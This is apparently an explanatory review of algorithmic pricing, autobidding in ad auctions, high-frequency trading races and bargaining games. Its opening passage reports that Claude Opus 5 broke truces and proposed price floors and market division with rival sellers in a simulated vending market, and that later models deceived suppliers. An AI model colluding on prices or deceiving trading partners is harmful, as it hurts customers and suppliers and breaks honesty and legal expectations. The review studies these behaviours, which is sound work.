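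Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and dividing products between the sellers.

It is harder to tell whether breaking truces was profitable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. But that figure matches the model's leaderboard score on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where each model runs a machine without competitors.

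Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that in September none of the three newest models colluded, although all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7, so a seller could do well in the Arena without a cartel. Four games are weak evidence that newer models have stopped colluding, especially since the model that most readily proposed collusion in June was also new.

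### Language models that set real prices

All of these results come from simulations in which the experimenters decided how buyers would respond to prices and whether the sellers could talk to each other.

Some companies let language models or related systems influence real prices. Fish and colleagues name the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, as recent adopters of generative-AI pricing tools. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta announced that such a tool determines part of its domestic ticket prices. They add that these uses are too recent to have produced much public data. Nobody has yet studied how language models affect real prices in the way Assad and colleagues studied pricing algorithms at German petrol stations.

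Models have also run small shops by themselves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines run by language models, with total sales of more than $14,000. In December 2026, the company introduced *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents invent businesses and compete to make the most real profit. Eight of the first businesses on its page had made eleven sales between them, and all eight were losing money. They include a funeral-programme printer and a translation service, which don't compete for the same customers. A test of whether deployed language models collude would need several of them selling similar goods to the same buyers, with a record of their prices and messages.

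## Bidding programs in advertising auctions

Buyers have to see a product before its price can attract them, and sellers compete for that attention in auctions. According to *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), autobidding is now the prevalent way to manage an advertising campaign. The advertiser states only a goal and a budget or target return, and software places the bids.

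When someone opens a page with room for an ad, an auction takes place while the page loads.

1. The site or its ad exchange announces the space, with some information about the page and the visitor.
2. Each advertiser's program estimates what the space is worth. If 2% of such visitors click, 5% of those who click buy, and a sale is worth $50, the space is worth 5 cents.
3. Each program turns its estimate into a bid.
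4. The auction picks a winner and sets the price, and the winner's ad appears.

Each auction takes a fraction of a second. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimated in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) that the New York Times website alone would sell over 25 million ads a day even with only one ad per page. Some advertisers build their own bidding programs or buy them from specialist firms. Others use one supplied by the company that runs the auction, such as Google's Smart Bidding.

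### First-price and second-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a space is worth $1.00 to an ordinary bidder, meaning one that wants the largest profit. In a second-price auction, the bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding $0.80 instead of $1.00 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between those amounts, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding $1.20 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $1.00 and $1.20, and then the bidder pays more than the space is worth. Bidding $1.00 is therefore best whatever the rivals do.

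In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder who values an ad slot at $1.00 can't profit by bidding $1.00. If the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1.00, a bid of b wins with probability b and earns b(1 − b) on average, which is highest at $0.50. The best bid is different against other rivals, so the bidder has to predict how they will bid.

Search engines sell several ad positions at once, usually in a generalized second-price auction, where each advertiser pays the next bid below its own for each click. Unlike in an ordinary second-price auction, bidding one's true value is not always best. Suppose a click is worth $1.00 to an advertiser, the top position brings 100 clicks and the next one 78, and two rivals bid $0.90 and $0.20. Bidding $1.00 wins the top position and earns the advertiser $10, while bidding $0.50 wins the next one and earns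 about $62.

Display advertising, such as banners on news sites, has largely moved to first-price auctions. Google's ad exchange switched in 2019, and Twitter followed for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers. Amazon uses a generalized second-price auction for sponsored products in its search results, according to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025).

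### Bids that climb and collapse

Overture, an early search advertising company that Yahoo later bought, ran first-price auctions in 2002 and 2003. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) explain why bids in such auctions never settle. For example, two advertisers might want the top position on a page, where a click is worth $0.60 to one and $0.80 to the other.

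1. Each outbids the other by a cent until the second advertiser bids $0.61.
2. The first advertiser will not go higher. It still gets the second position, so it drops to the minimum bid of $0.05.
3. The second advertiser now needs only $0.06 to stay on top, so it drops too, and the climb starts again.

No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium, because one of the two bidders can always gain by changing its bid. Bids rise step by step and then drop, the reverse of the cycle that resetting programs produce on Amazon, where prices fall step by step and then jump.

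Overture itself supplied an autobidder that followed these steps, raising a bid by a cent when that won a better position and lowering it when the advertiser was overpaying. Edelman and Ostrovsky examined a year of bids in 1,000 of Overture's largest keyword markets and found the sawtooth pattern in most markets and at most times. This is an early and well-documented case of deployed programs repeating a cycle of bids.

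The advertiser who valued the top position most held it only about half the time. The cycle also cost Overture money in its busiest markets. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes from the others, so that each does best by bidding its true value. Revenue would have been at least 7% higher for keywords with at least ten bidders, but by the same method it would have been about a third lower across all keywords. Both are low estimates, because the researchers used an advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value, and the true value may have been higher.

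The instability continued under second-price rules. In 2005, after Google and Yahoo had adopted them, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten search terms every seven minutes or so for twelve days. On both sites, the median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes. They suspected cycles but could not see the bids to confirm them. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* later found evidence of cycles in detailed bidding records from two leading search engines. Its model allows cycles under both first-price and second-price rules. One reason is that a second-price bidder can raise what the winner pays, at almost no cost to itself, by bidding a cent less than the winner.

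### Bidders that learn

Overture's autobidder followed a fixed rule, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two programs that used Q-learning, like those in the pricing simulations. Each program valued every item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If they tied, each won half the time. The researchers ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. The table shows the critical discount factor for keeping bids at 0.05 under the threat of a permanent return to 0.95.

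| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Each bidder's profit if both bid 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Profit from outbidding a rival at 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Each bidder's profit if both bid 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average price the programs paid | 0.24 | 0.95 |

In a single auction, both formats have the same equilibrium, in which both bidders bid 0.95. In a repeated auction, both formats allow low bids at almost the same discount factor, and the programs had a discount factor of 0.99. So neither the single-auction nor the repeated-auction theory predicts the gap in the last row.

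Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference between first-price and second-price auctions to what the winner learns. Suppose both programs bid 0.30 and one tries 0.50. In a first-price auction, it wins more often but soon learns that 0.35 would win just as often for less. Meanwhile, the loser tries other bids, and when the two programs next bid the same amount, that amount tends to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the same whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so nothing pulls its bid back down. When the researchers added an artificial pull towards lower bids, second-price bidding also fell below the competitive level.

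These programs had no memory of past bids, so they could not punish a rival for outbidding them. In a longer run where they never stopped experimenting, they moved among several low bids instead of settling on one. Against a rival whose bid stayed fixed, either program would have learned to bid one step higher. The low bids therefore look more like failed learning than a collusive strategy, though the auctioneer loses the same amount either way.

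A small change to the rules removed most of the effect. After every auction, Banchio and Skrzypacz told each bidder what it would have had to bid to win, so the programs could update their profit estimates for every bid, not just the one they had made. Both then bid close to the competitive level. Without this information, a program that has moved up from 0.30 to 0.35 still has a higher estimate for 0.30 and drifts back. With it, the program lowers that estimate because a bid of 0.30 would now lose. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the information could backfire with programs that, unlike these, keep track of past bids, because they could use it to take turns winning.

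Later simulations suggest that the gap between the formats is less general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low first-price bids depend on the starting values in the programs' tables, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set very high. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the format made almost no difference to revenue when the bidders used Q-learning. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders used contextual bandits, which are learning methods that take the details of each auction into account, and first-price auctions earned more when the bidders spread a fixed budget over many auctions. An exchange choosing a format would need to know which bidding programs its customers use. Many of these programs now work towards a budget or target instead of maximising profit.

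### Autobidders with a target return

An advertiser might tell its autobidder to win as many sales as possible while earning at least $3 of sales for each dollar spent. The program then maximises the total value of the spaces it wins, subject to

total value ≥ τ × total spending,

where τ is the target return. Profit does not appear in this goal. An ordinary bidder never pays more for a space than it is worth, but an autobidder can do so whenever cheap wins elsewhere keep its average above the target. In a second-price auction, its best method is to multiply every value by the same number and bid the result.

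Suppose two ad slots go on sale in separate second-price auctions. Advertiser A values slot 1 at $1.00 and slot 2 at $0.05, while B values only slot 2, at $1.00. Both have a target return of 1, so each may spend up to the value it receives.

| | A's value | B's value | Ordinary bidders | Autobidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | $1.00 | $0 | A wins, pays $0 | A wins, pays $0 |
| Slot 2 | $0.05 | $1.00 | B wins, pays $0.05 | A wins, pays $1.00 |
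| Total value | | | $2.00 | $1.05 |

Because A pays nothing for slot 1, its autobidder can bid $1.50 for slot 2, beat B's bid of $1.00 and pay $1.00. It gets $1.05 of value from the two slots for $1.00, so it still meets its target. B would have to pay $1.50 to win back a slot worth $1.00 to it, which would break its own target. Advertiser A has spent $1.00 on a slot worth $0.05 to it, and the seller's revenue has risen from $0.05 to $1.00. This matters when the seller also supplies the autobidder, because the supplier then profits from the advertiser's loss.

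B could have prevented this by bidding $2.00 first. Winning slot 2 would then have cost A $2.00 and made it miss its target, so A would have yielded, and B would have paid only A's losing bid. The game resembles Chicken, because each autobidder does better if the other yields, but if both bid high, the winner misses its target. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) found a similar sensitivity to the starting point, according to Aggarwal and colleagues' survey. Two simple autobidders can have two stable outcomes, and their opening bids determine which one they reach. Three autobidders can cycle for ever even when an equilibrium exists.

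The loss in the example is close to the worst possible. In *Autobidding with Constraints* (2019), Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that the total value at equilibrium is at least half of the best possible total. Value here means the most that advertisers would pay for what they get, given their targets and budgets. The argument for targets of 1 and no budgets is as follows.

1. In the best allocation, each slot goes to the advertiser that values it most. Some slots already do so at equilibrium, and their value is part of the equilibrium total.
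2. For every other slot, the advertiser that should have won bids at least its value and loses. The winner therefore pays at least that much.
3. Total payments cannot exceed the equilibrium total, because every autobidder meets its target.
4. The value in step 2 is thus no larger than the equilibrium total, and the best total is at most twice as large.

In the example, slot 2 was worth $1.00 to B, and A paid $1.00 for it out of a total value of $1.05. If A valued slot 2 at $0.01, the total value would be $1.01 out of a possible $2.01 or less, almost exactly half.

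In *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022) proved the same bound for first-price auctions and showed that no auction that always sells to the highest bidder can guarantee more. With two bidders, choosing the winner partly at random when the bids are close raises the guarantee to about 56%, but the advantage disappears as the number of bidders grows.

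An exchange that knows the advertisers' values can do better. One method in the Google survey adds a bonus to each bid in proportion to the bidder's value. If the bonus equals the value, B's bid of $1.00 for slot 2 counts as $2.00, and A would have to pay $1.95 to beat it, more than its target allows. These results all concern the worst case and don't measure how much value real ad auctions lose.

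### Inferring advertisers' values from their bids

Measuring that loss requires knowing what each ad is worth to each advertiser, but an exchange has only the bids. Economists usually infer the values by assuming that the bids are in equilibrium, which is hard to believe when bids change several times an hour. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that each advertiser has low regret compared with the best single bid in hindsight.

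Suppose an advertiser's bids brought 100 clicks for $30. The auction records show that a fixed higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $50, and a fixed lower one 70 clicks for $15. If a click is worth v, the advertiser has no regret about the higher bid when

100v − 30 ≥ 120v − 50,

so v is at most $1.00. By the same reasoning, it has no regret about the lower bid when v is at least $0.50. Comparing more bids narrows the range, and allowing some regret widens it. To get a single figure, the researchers picked the value that gave the smallest regret relative to the best fixed bid's profit.

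They applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids so often that software was probably doing it. They commonly bid as much as 40% less than their estimated values. Regret was close to zero for some of their ads, as in an equilibrium. It was clearly higher for most, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the bidders were still learning.

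These advertisers' true values were unknown, so *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested the method on 120 people with assigned values. They bid in groups of five in 1,500 simulated ad auctions over 25 minutes. The players kept changing their bids to the end, yet the method was at least as accurate as those that assume an equilibrium. It did poorly for players with low values, who kept overbidding for positions they should have let go. Players with the lowest value earned less than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest value fell less than 6% short. A program should be less prone to overbidding out of frustration, but the Bing results still depend on the nine advertisers having learned reasonably well.

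### Agencies that bid for competitors

Many advertisers leave their bidding to a marketing agency, which may also represent their rivals. Suppose two clients of one agency value a click at $1.00 and $0.80, and the best outside bid is $0.30. If the clients bid separately in a second-price auction, the winner pays $0.80. If the agency lowers the losing client's bid below $0.30, the winner pays $0.30. One decision-maker has replaced two, as when landlords share pricing software, but here the price falls and the seller of the ads earns less.

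In 2021, the economists Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to study how mergers between agencies affected Google's revenue. The mergers left competing advertisers represented by the same agency, and the economists estimated that the average resulting rise in concentration cut Google's revenue by about 11%. This evidence comes from a deployed market, but it concerns joint bidding by an intermediary, not programs that learned to cooperate.

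### When programs set both prices and bids

Low bids may help shoppers if sellers pass on the savings. Zhao and Berman simulated two sellers on a platform like Amazon whose Q-learning programs chose both a price and a bid for the sponsored position. Sellers that cooperate raise their prices but lower their bids, because advertising is a cost. When searching took a lot of effort and shoppers looked only at the top of the page, the savings on ads outweighed the gain from high prices. The programs then settled on prices below the competitive level, and both sellers and shoppers were better off. The platform could gain too, since its commission on extra sales could exceed the advertising revenue it lost.

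Zhao and Berman then looked for this pattern in Amazon data covering more than 2,000 search terms and two million products. Prices were lower where shoppers' search costs and the use of pricing algorithms were both high, as the simulation predicts. But they had to infer algorithm use from how sellers' prices moved together, and other differences between products could produce the same pattern. They also simulated a first-price auction, while Amazon uses a generalized second-price auction. They expect this to matter little, but there is some reason to doubt that, because Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs learned to bid low only under first-price rules.

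### Language models in a bidding game

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Every player paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it, so this was not an ad auction. With two players and a resource worth 2 to each, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, and each then earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. However, a player whose opponent bids 0.1 does best by bidding about 0.35, which earns it 1.21 while the opponent earns 0.35, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

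When told to consider only the current round, the models settled at the equilibrium. In a ten-round version, the researchers told the models that lowering all bids together would save everyone money, and advised each one to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Two models then moved close to the best joint outcome, even though theory predicts no cooperation when both players know which round is last. In larger groups, the models managed this only if they could see each player's bid, and not just the total. The experiment shows that the models can carry out the plan a bidding cartel would need when the instructions describe it, but does not show that they would find it themselves.

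## Trading programs: races, stampedes and quiet markets

Programs on a stock exchange also compete in fractions of a second, but they play several games at once. They race to trade at an outdated price, they may have to sell before others do, and those with good information would all earn more if none traded on it too aggressively.

### The speed race

An exchange keeps a list, called the order book, of traders' offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Suppose a program has offered to sell a share at £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.05. Until the program cancels its offer, a buyer can gain 5 pence by accepting it. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the fastest buyer takes the whole profit, even if a hundred programs saw the news at the same moment. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

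Suppose two firms compete for such profits, worth 10 in total. They split the profits if they are equally fast, and otherwise the faster firm takes them all. A faster link to the exchange costs 3.

| | Rival buys no link | Rival buys the link |
|---|---|---|
| Buy no link | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Buy the link | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in investment, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes. Buying the link pays whatever the rival does, yet when both firms buy, each ends up with 2 instead of 5. Unlike cooperation on prices, cooperation here would not harm customers, because the prize comes from slower traders either way and the two firms would only save the cost of their links.

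If each firm could see what the other had spent, a discount factor of (7 − 5) / (7 − 2) = 0.4 would be enough to sustain an agreement to stay slow. In practice the race has sped up, perhaps because a newcomer could take the whole prize from firms that kept to such an agreement.

With more firms, the game resembles Chicken. Three fast firms earn 10/3 − 3 = 0.33 each, but if a fourth joins, each of the four loses 0.50. Every firm therefore wants the others to stay out, so only a few should end up racing.

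### What failed messages reveal

Most market data show only the messages that changed the order book, so they leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. When a program tries to accept an offer that is gone, or to cancel one that somebody has already accepted, the exchange sends a reply that it is too late. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained these missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Their data contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the shares of 350 large companies. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed.

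| Races in London | |
|---|---|
| Races per FTSE 100 share per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Six most active firms | 82% of wins, 87% of losses |

The margins are so small that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order, and the message that arrived slightly later won. The six firms did about 80% of the sniping but had posted only 42% of the offers that racers accepted, which means that much of the money went to them from other traders.

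Aquilina and colleagues put the cost of the races at about 0.5 basis points of trading volume, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Traders who post offers have to recover their losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and the researchers estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of this gap to investors by 17%. They estimated that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in the world's stock markets. The global figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

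Few outsiders can repeat the measurement. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) describes orders at the Chicago futures exchange that arrive within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the exchange's public data leave out the failed messages that would confirm it.

### Batch auctions and the case against them

The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, collecting orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then carrying out all compatible trades at a single price. In the example, every fast program's order for the £10.00 share would land in the same batch, so the programs would have to outbid one another. This would push the price close to £10.05 and leave little profit for the winner. Being 10 microseconds faster would help only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the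 interval, or one time in 10,000. With almost nothing to gain, neither firm would pay 3 for a link.

An industry lobbyist quoted by Aquilina and colleagues dismissed widespread latency arbitrage as "a myth". The researchers say that households saving for retirement need not worry about a cost this small. A 17% saving would still be substantial for a large investor. The researchers add that electronic trading has lowered trading costs overall, though a batch auction would keep trading electronic and change only its timing.

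Exchanges may resist switching to batch auctions. An exchange that switched while its competitors traded continuously might lose traders who want an immediate deal. Exchanges also earn money from the race by selling fast data and space near their computers. According to *Liquid Speed* (2019), they build extra capacity for bursts of racing, and as much as 90% of that high-speed capacity may sit idle for 90% of the day. Regulators have investigated high-speed trading in several countries without agreeing on a remedy.

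### Bidding wars between blockchain bots

On a blockchain, computers add transactions to a shared record in blocks, and some exchanges run entirely on such a record. Arbitrage bots are programs that look for price differences between these exchanges, or for a customer's large order that they can trade ahead of. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) documented how these bots competed for the earliest position in the next block. Whoever assembled the block usually put the transactions with the highest fees first, and the bots could see one another's offers, so the bots kept raising their fees. The researchers called these contests priority gas auctions, after gas, the unit in which the network measures fees.

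A blockchain already collects orders in batches, but the trades inside a block still happen one after another. The competition to trade first therefore shifted from speed to fees, although bots also kept paying for faster connections. This suggests that batching alone would not remove the reward for trading first on a stock exchange, and that filling every order in a batch at a single price matters too.

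Two bots competing for a prize of 10 may keep outbidding each other until the fee is close to 10, if they can see each other's offers. The fee goes to whoever assembles the block, so it is not wasted, unlike money spent on cables. But Daian and colleagues showed that high fees can endanger the blockchain itself. If a recent block contains a large enough fee, another participant can profit by trying to replace that block and collect the fee.

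Since 2021, much of the bidding on Ethereum, the largest blockchain of this kind, has moved to private channels where bots submit sealed bids. The bots can no longer respond to each other's offers, so something closer to a first-price auction has largely replaced the open bidding wars. Priority gas auctions continue on some newer networks, including Base, where *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026) studies them. The paper also reports that Arbitrum's governing organisation voted on 23 September 2026 to adopt them.

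### Why selling first can pay

Racing programs compete for small profits in normal times. A stampede can begin when traders fear that others are about to sell. Suppose two funds each hold a share in the same company, worth 10 if neither sells. The first to sell gets 9. The price then drops far enough to trigger the other fund's loss limit, and its program has to sell at 5. If both try to sell at once, each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 7 on average.

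| | Other holds | Other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| Sell | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Both funds do best by holding, but a fund should hold only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. A rumour can therefore start a stampede even if neither fund believes it, as long as each thinks the other might.

The loss limit is essential to this game because a fund that can wait for the price to recover still has a share worth 10, so it should hold no matter what the other fund does. Borrowed money has the same effect as a loss limit if the lender can demand repayment when the price falls.

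### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, released their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). Their account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, begins with a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

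1. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought many of the contracts at first, as did other investors.
3. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.
4. The exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.
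5. Many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders were selling mostly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The report compared this to a game of hot potato. The trading also shows the flaw in the fund company's rule, which treated high volume as a sign of many willing buyers. The rule called for selling about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute based on those 27,000 alone.

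Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded these futures that day and on the three days before. They found that slower market makers changed their pattern of buying and selling as prices fell, but high-frequency traders did not. The fastest programs stayed in the market and kept getting rid of contracts quickly, as they usually did, so they did not rescue it. Together, the two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund company wanted to sell.

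The selling game therefore describes only part of the crash. The program that started it followed a fixed rule and ignored the price, so it was not racing to sell first. The game fits the high-frequency traders better, because each was trying to sell its contracts before the price fell further. It may also explain why a pause of only five seconds helped, since nobody could sell first during the pause and buyers had time to return. The official report, quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, concluded that interacting programs "can quickly erode liquidity and result in disorderly markets".

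### Programs that make the same mistake

The trading programs of 2010 followed different rules and still made the market's fall worse. If many funds used the same AI model, they might also start selling at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using more advanced AI to trade could take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, amplifying the shock. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* raised a related concern in September 2026, that agents built on the same model may share its errors.

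Suppose ten funds' programs each have a 5% chance of misreading a harmless headline as a reason to sell. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten sell is about one in ten trillion. If all ten run on one model and make the same mistake, the chance is one in twenty. In both cases an average of 0.5 funds sell by mistake, so testing each program separately would not reveal the difference.

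Real trading agents that share a model may still behave differently, because funds may give them different data, instructions and loss limits. The warnings describe a plausible way for a crash to start, but they are not evidence that shared AI models have caused one.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Informed traders can profit together by trading too little, the opposite of a stampede. Suppose two of them know that a security is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they buy x and y units and both pay the final price, the first earns x(12 − x − y). The table shows their profits in dollars.

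| | Rival buys 3 | Rival buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| Buy 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, the equilibrium is for each trader to buy 4, while a cartel would have each buy 3. Holding back hurts whoever sells to them too cheaply and everyone who relies on the price for information, because the price then closes only $6 of the $12 gap, compared with $8 when the traders compete.

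*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated this game with Q-learning programs like those in the pricing studies. A new security appeared in each period and expired at the end of it. Two programs knew its true value and chose how much to trade. Other traders bought and sold at random, and a third group bought whenever the price was below its usual level, regardless of news. A market maker set the price after seeing the total of the programs' and random traders' orders.

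In a market with little random trading, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn. This raised their profits by about 10%, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more ($18 each instead of $16 in the table).

The programs reached these profits in two ways, one of which was learned punishment. A program could not see its rival's orders, but it remembered the last price and the last true value. If the price had moved unusually far towards the true value, one of the programs had probably traded too much, and both then traded aggressively for a period or two before easing off. Both did this when Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more for a single period. When they removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared. Because random trades also move the price, a rule like this sometimes punishes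 a rival that did not trade too much.

The other way was shared over-caution, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order earns 5 on average and a small one earns 4, but luck makes the results vary. After bad luck, a program may estimate that large orders earn only 3, so it switches to small orders and hardly ever corrects the estimate. If good luck raises the estimate to 7, the program keeps placing large orders until the estimate comes back down to 5. Only underestimates last, and random trading affects large orders most, so both programs end up trading too little, which benefits both. When the researchers forced one of these programs to trade more, it earned more that period and its rival did not respond.

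Which of the two appeared depended on the market.

| Random trading | Investors who ignore news | What kept profits high |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Many | Punishment |
| A lot | Many | Over-caution |
| Any amount | Few | Over-caution |

Programs can punish a rival only if the price reveals what it did, and heavy random trading hides this. When few investors ignore the news, the market maker watches orders closely for clues to the true value. Informed traders then keep their orders small to avoid revealing what they know, so the price depends mostly on chance. More random trading weakened punishment but strengthened over-caution, so profits were highest when random trading was either very low or very high. A higher discount factor raised profits only where the programs used punishment. Adding more informed programs reduced collusion in both kinds of market.

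In both cases, prices contained less information and were further from true values, and a random order moved the market more. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting programs' memory could prevent punishment but make over-caution worse. But in their test, removing the last price did not have this effect when there was little random trading, so the warning applies mainly to noisier markets.

### Whether this is collusion, and whether it happens

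Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. This is largely a dispute about the word "collusion", since tacit collusion by definition involves no agreement. The objection is stronger when applied to over-caution, where neither program deters the other.

Trading programs, like pricing programs, have the problem of learning slowly. These simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one trade a second around the clock would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues answer, as Werner did for pricing, that firms can train their programs in simulated markets first, and add that hedge funds often do.

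Other simulations give mixed results. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) cites work by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou on electricity markets, in which bidding programs briefly punished a rival and then recovered, but only under some market conditions. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a learning program took business from a rival and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. But that contest was zero-sum, so the two programs had nothing to gain from cooperating.

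There is no field evidence yet that learning programs collude on a real exchange. Dou and colleagues describe their simulations as a proof of concept, though they note that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning and that leading hedge funds are adopting similar tools. The evidence on human traders is clearer. In 1994, Christie and Schultz showed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The dealers began using odd eighths soon after the finding became public. To look for a similar pattern among learning programs, researchers would need to know which accounts use them and when they started, and exchanges do not publish that information.

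## Agents that bargain with each other over a price

Two agents haggling over a used bicycle can trade only with each other, whereas a trader on an exchange who dislikes one price can wait for another. Suppose the seller won't take less than $40 and the buyer won't pay more than $70. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $30 difference is the gain they have to divide, which economists call the surplus.

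In the simplest version of the game, each agent either insists on $20 of the surplus or settles for as little as $10. If both are willing to settle, they split the surplus evenly.

| | Seller settles | Seller insists |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer settles | 15, 15 | 10, 20 |
| Buyer insists | 20, 10 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each insists one time in three, so one deal in nine fails.

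### Patience and the first offer

Most haggling takes more than one offer. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved a game in which two sides take turns proposing how to split a surplus, with no limit on the number of offers. Each side values a share less the later it gets it, with a discount factor of δ₁ for the side that opens and δ₂ for the other. Let x be the share the opening side keeps when it proposes, and y the share the other side keeps when it proposes.

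1. If the second side rejects an offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y now. The opening side therefore offers exactly δ₂y and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y.
2. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x.
3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the side that makes the first offer gets 0.53 of the surplus, so a buyer who goes first pays about $54 for the bicycle. If the seller's discount factor is only 0.8, that buyer gets 0.71 and pays about $49. The impatient seller gets only 0.36 even when it makes the first offer.

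The advantage of making the first offer disappears as both sides become more patient, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes for equal discount factors. Agents can exchange offers within seconds, so it should hardly matter which one goes first. But if a deal loses value twice as fast for the seller as for the buyer, the buyer gets about two-thirds of the surplus, however quickly they exchange offers. The time pressure usually comes from the principal, who may be moving house on Friday, and an agent that reveals this weakens its own position.

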